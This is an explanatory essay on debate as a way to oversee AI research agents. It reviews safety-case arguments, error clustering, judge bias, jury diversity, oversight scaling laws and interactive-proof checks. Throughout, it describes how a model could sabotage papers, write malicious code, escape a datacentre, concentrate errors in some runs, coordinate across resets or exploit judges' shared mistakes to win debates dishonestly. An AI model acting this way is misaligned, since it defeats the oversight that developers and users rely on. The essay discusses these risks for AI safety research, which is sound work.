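The questions a model gets in deployment will differ from those in training, and the model may behave differently once it can tell that training is over. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose training the model throughout deployment. Debaters would argue about every answer it gives and every action it takes, and developers would update it on the verdicts every k steps.

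This premise needs evidence that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. It would fail if a change in behaviour did damage before the next update. Whether that is possible depends on how much harm the agent can do in k steps, so the third premise relies on the fourth.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. They are hopeful about the missing pieces, especially better protocols and better human judgement, but most of their evidence boxes describe research that nobody has done.

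*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at release, whereas safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The objection applies only partly here, because the debate sketch covers training and continues through use. But it does identify a real omission, since Buhl and colleagues list three ways the agent could cause harm (sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre) and work through only the first.

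### Many small decisions and one large one

Debate training can at best limit the share of answers that are wrong. The protection this gives depends on how much harm a single wrong answer can do.

Buhl and colleagues borrow a definition of low stakes from Christiano. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, and k the number of decisions before the next training update. The model can then do at most ρk of damage before that update. If no decision can do more than $1,000 of damage and updates come every 50 decisions, the limit is $50,000. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. Correcting the model afterwards is no use if a single decision can destroy most of what is at risk.

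Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a run, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If any one error would be a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a catastrophe takes at least ten errors in the same run, the chance is about one in nine million.

The second figure is reassuring only if errors are independent, and a model attempting sabotage would concentrate its errors in some runs. The same error rate allows 1,000 errors over 1,000 runs, which is enough for ten errors in each of 100 runs and none in the rest. A low average alone therefore doesn't rule out sabotage in 10% of runs.

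Buhl and colleagues call this step of their case straightforward, and base it on the expected number of bad actions in a run and the number needed for sabotage. They allow for malice by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the datacentre so that errors can't build up from one run to the next. But the calculation also needs a limit on how errors cluster within a run, which retraining during the run may provide if it happens often enough. Copies of one model might also coordinate across resets without communicating, because they reason alike.

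As an extra safeguard, a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the finished paper is sound, and developers use the paper only if it passes n debates in a row. If a false paper has an independent 30% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has about a 77% chance of passing all five. But if a false paper passes because it exploits a consistent error by the judge, later debates are no more likely to catch it than the first.

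For high-stakes decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many possible actions and debating them before any takes effect. This gives the judge a chance to reject a disastrous action, but it doesn't help if the judge mistakes that action for a good one. They also think it's plausible that people make fewer errors where errors would be most severe. That would help a great deal, but their evidence doesn't show whether it's true.

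### Mistakes that judges share

A dishonest debater can repeatedly exploit a judge's consistent mistake, such as believing that 91 is prime. The critic may also learn to stop objecting during training.

Many people, for instance, wrongly believe that a result with a p-value below 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of being true. If the judges of the research agent all believe this, a proposer can defend a weak study by citing its p-value. A critic that correctly objects will lose, and training will make it object less often. Eventually the proposer relies on the mistake and the critic stops challenging it. An overseer who reads the transcript sees two capable systems agreeing on a point that the judges also find obvious. Further training on such debates reinforces the mistake.

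Longer debates can give a dishonest debater more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes, because the debaters choose which claim finally reaches the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of ordinary questions, and each question the debate could reach independently has the same 2% chance of being misjudged. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate to only one question, it has a 2% chance of finding one the judge gets wrong. With ten questions to choose from, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. An opponent may be able to steer the debate away from these questions, but only if the rules allow it.

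In 2025, Irving suggested a debate protocol based on the assumption that people are right most of the time about a natural range of questions. The protocol would compare those questions with the ones judges face in debates, and report uncertainty when the two differ too much. For example, it would report uncertainty if 2% of ordinary questions about research depended on the meaning of a p-value, but 40% of the questions that ended debates did.

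Such a rule can limit the damage. If people are wrong about 2% of ordinary questions, and no question comes up more than five times as often in debates as it ordinarily would, then people are wrong about at most 10% of the questions they are asked in debates. A limit of 50 times would guarantee nothing, since 50 × 2% is 100%.

The proposal needs a set of ordinary questions that people judge reliably, and a way to recognise when new questions differ from them. Irving accepted that the proposal could fail if the most important questions differ too much from the familiar ones and debaters can't find a way to build up from what people already judge well. The protocol would then abstain so often that developers would have a reason to use something else.

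Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. An honest critic could then keep the dispute away from p-values, or insist on settling it another way. But a dishonest debater could block the question that would expose it by calling the judge biased. The rule would need a way to test such claims, or a penalty for making them, and neither is easy to design when the people who would settle the matter share the bias.

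### Juries with different blind spots

Even if every judge makes systematic errors, different judges may make different ones. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

A made-up example shows how much the diversity matters. Each judge is wrong about 2% of questions, the judges decide by majority vote, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 questions.

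| Jury | Questions the majority gets wrong | Expected number among 1,000 | Chance that at least one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2% | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| Three judges with unrelated mistakes | 0.12% | 1.2 | 69% |
| Five judges with unrelated mistakes | 0.008% | 0.08 | 7% |
| Five judges who share half their mistakes | About 1% | 10 | Nearly 100% |

A dishonest debater has almost no chance of finding a way to fool five judges whose mistakes are unrelated. If the judges share half their mistakes, it has ten ways to fool them, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't reduce that number.

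The calculation depends on two assumptions that an overseer would struggle to verify. Each judge must be right much more often than wrong, and the judges' mistakes must be unrelated on the questions debaters choose. People who went to similar universities, or models trained on similar text, may disagree about many things and still share the beliefs that a debater would exploit. Measuring their disagreement on ordinary questions could therefore make their mistakes seem more independent than they are. In the panel experiments, having copies of one model vote on the same debate improved little on a single verdict.

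During training, debaters that face the same jury thousands of times will learn which mistakes a majority of jurors share, even if there are few such mistakes. Drawing jurors from a large and varied pool makes this harder, because an argument then has to persuade most possible juries. But an honest argument that only a minority of people can follow may then lose as well.

### When the gap in ability grows

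All of these premises get harder to defend as the gap in ability between AI systems and their judges grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tried to estimate how fast. It treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured how success in four such games depended on the players' general ability. It expressed ability in Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about 91% in a direct contest.

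They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one until that model can be trusted to oversee the next. Across a gap of 400 points, the estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved hidden roles, backdoors in code and a war game. All four rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger.

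Debate did far better than the alternatives, but it still failed almost half the time, which is too often to justify trust. If an overseer had to cross three such gaps, with the same independent chance of success at each, it would cross all three only 14% of the time.

How far one can extend these figures depends on the shape of the curve. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at each game rises in a straight line with general ability, between a level below which a model can't play at all and a level above which more ability doesn't help. A small change in the slope has large effects outside the measured range. For example, if there are no intermediate overseers, and the dishonest side's advantage in Elo points is sG − a, where G is the gap in general ability, s is the slope and a is the advantage from defending the truth, then the overseer succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^((sG − a)/400)).

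| Gap in general ability (G) | s = 0.3, a = 130 | s = 0.6, a = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51% | 51% |
| 800 | 35% | 21% |
| 1,200 | 21% | 6% |

Both lines fit a success rate of 51% at a gap of 400 points, but their predictions at 1,200 points differ by more than a factor of three. If the advantage of truth grows with the debaters' skill, as it did in the experiments by Khan and colleagues on hidden stories, success could decline more slowly than either line predicts. But that growth may have come from their models' honesty training, which an overseer can't count on in a stronger system.

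People disagree widely about what lies beyond the measured range. In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated each other for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, largely about scalable oversight. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

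The debate-based safety case doesn't settle this dispute. Buhl and colleagues assume a slightly superhuman agent, partly because they think such an agent couldn't manipulate its own training. They hope that systems at that level, used carefully, could help with the research needed to align stronger ones. Someone could accept all four premises for the first agent and still doubt that its research would be good enough, or come soon enough, to align the next one.

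Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to study the problem with mathematical models, scaled-down experiments and tests on the strongest current models. The reasoning is that existing systems are all weaker than a superintelligence, but a small experiment can reproduce a particular difficulty, such as a debater that knows much more than its judge. Judging whether the small experiment includes the difficulties that matter also requires extrapolation.

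### Checking one model's claim step by step

A person can also gain grounds for trust by questioning a single model, without an opponent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, asked when such questioning justifies accepting a claim that the person couldn't have worked out. The set-up resembles consultancy, except that the model's explanations, however persuasive, count only if they pass a check with a known upper limit on its chance of missing a false claim.

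The person has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, they choose something to check and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and the person accepts it once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. They reject it as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before the evidence reaches the threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever strategy the model uses and even if the person adapts the questions to its answers.

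In one of their examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/J.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many requirements are violated. If ten of 100 requirements are violated, the chance that m random checks all pass is 0.9ᵐ, so 29 checks bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. If only one is violated, that takes 299 random checks, and the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements.

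More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. Suppose a correct schedule passes each check 99% of the time. It would then pass 29 checks about 75% of the time, but 299 checks only about 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for review lengths that keep both kinds of error low, given how much effort each check takes, how expert the reviewer is and how quickly they tire.

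Some tasks allow much stronger checks. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. A wrong C fails this check at least half the time, so it passes five checks, each with a new random list, at most 1 time in 32. Zhang and colleagues give an example, with assumed levels of mental effort, in which five such checks can meet both error targets but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort can't.

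This approach has an advantage over debate for single important decisions because its limit applies to each false claim separately. A low average error across many questions gives little assurance about any one of them. The approach also allows for human error. Zhang and colleagues define truth independently of the reviewer and require a limit on how often the reviewer gets a check wrong, whereas doubly-efficient debate and the single-adviser protocols treat human judgements as the standard of correctness.

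It lacks a critic to point out a single bad step among many. Someone must also supply the limits on error for each task. For schedules and matrices, these limits follow from the structure of the problem. Nobody knows how to derive one for the claim that a research plan contains no serious oversight, which is the kind of claim that motivated debate.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model replaced the person as verifier, using very hard questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. With some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told a model to defend. The guarantee depends on how reliably a person would carry out the checks, which the simulations didn't measure because no people took part.

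### Use by developers

No AI developer appears to have reported using debate to train a released model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have trained models to debate in research experiments. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2026 results as the first evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking when researchers retrain all of a highly capable model's parameters on problems where it can still improve.

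According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents. To use debate in a safety case, a developer would have to show that debate still rewarded correct answers on the company's own research questions, for which it has no answer key.
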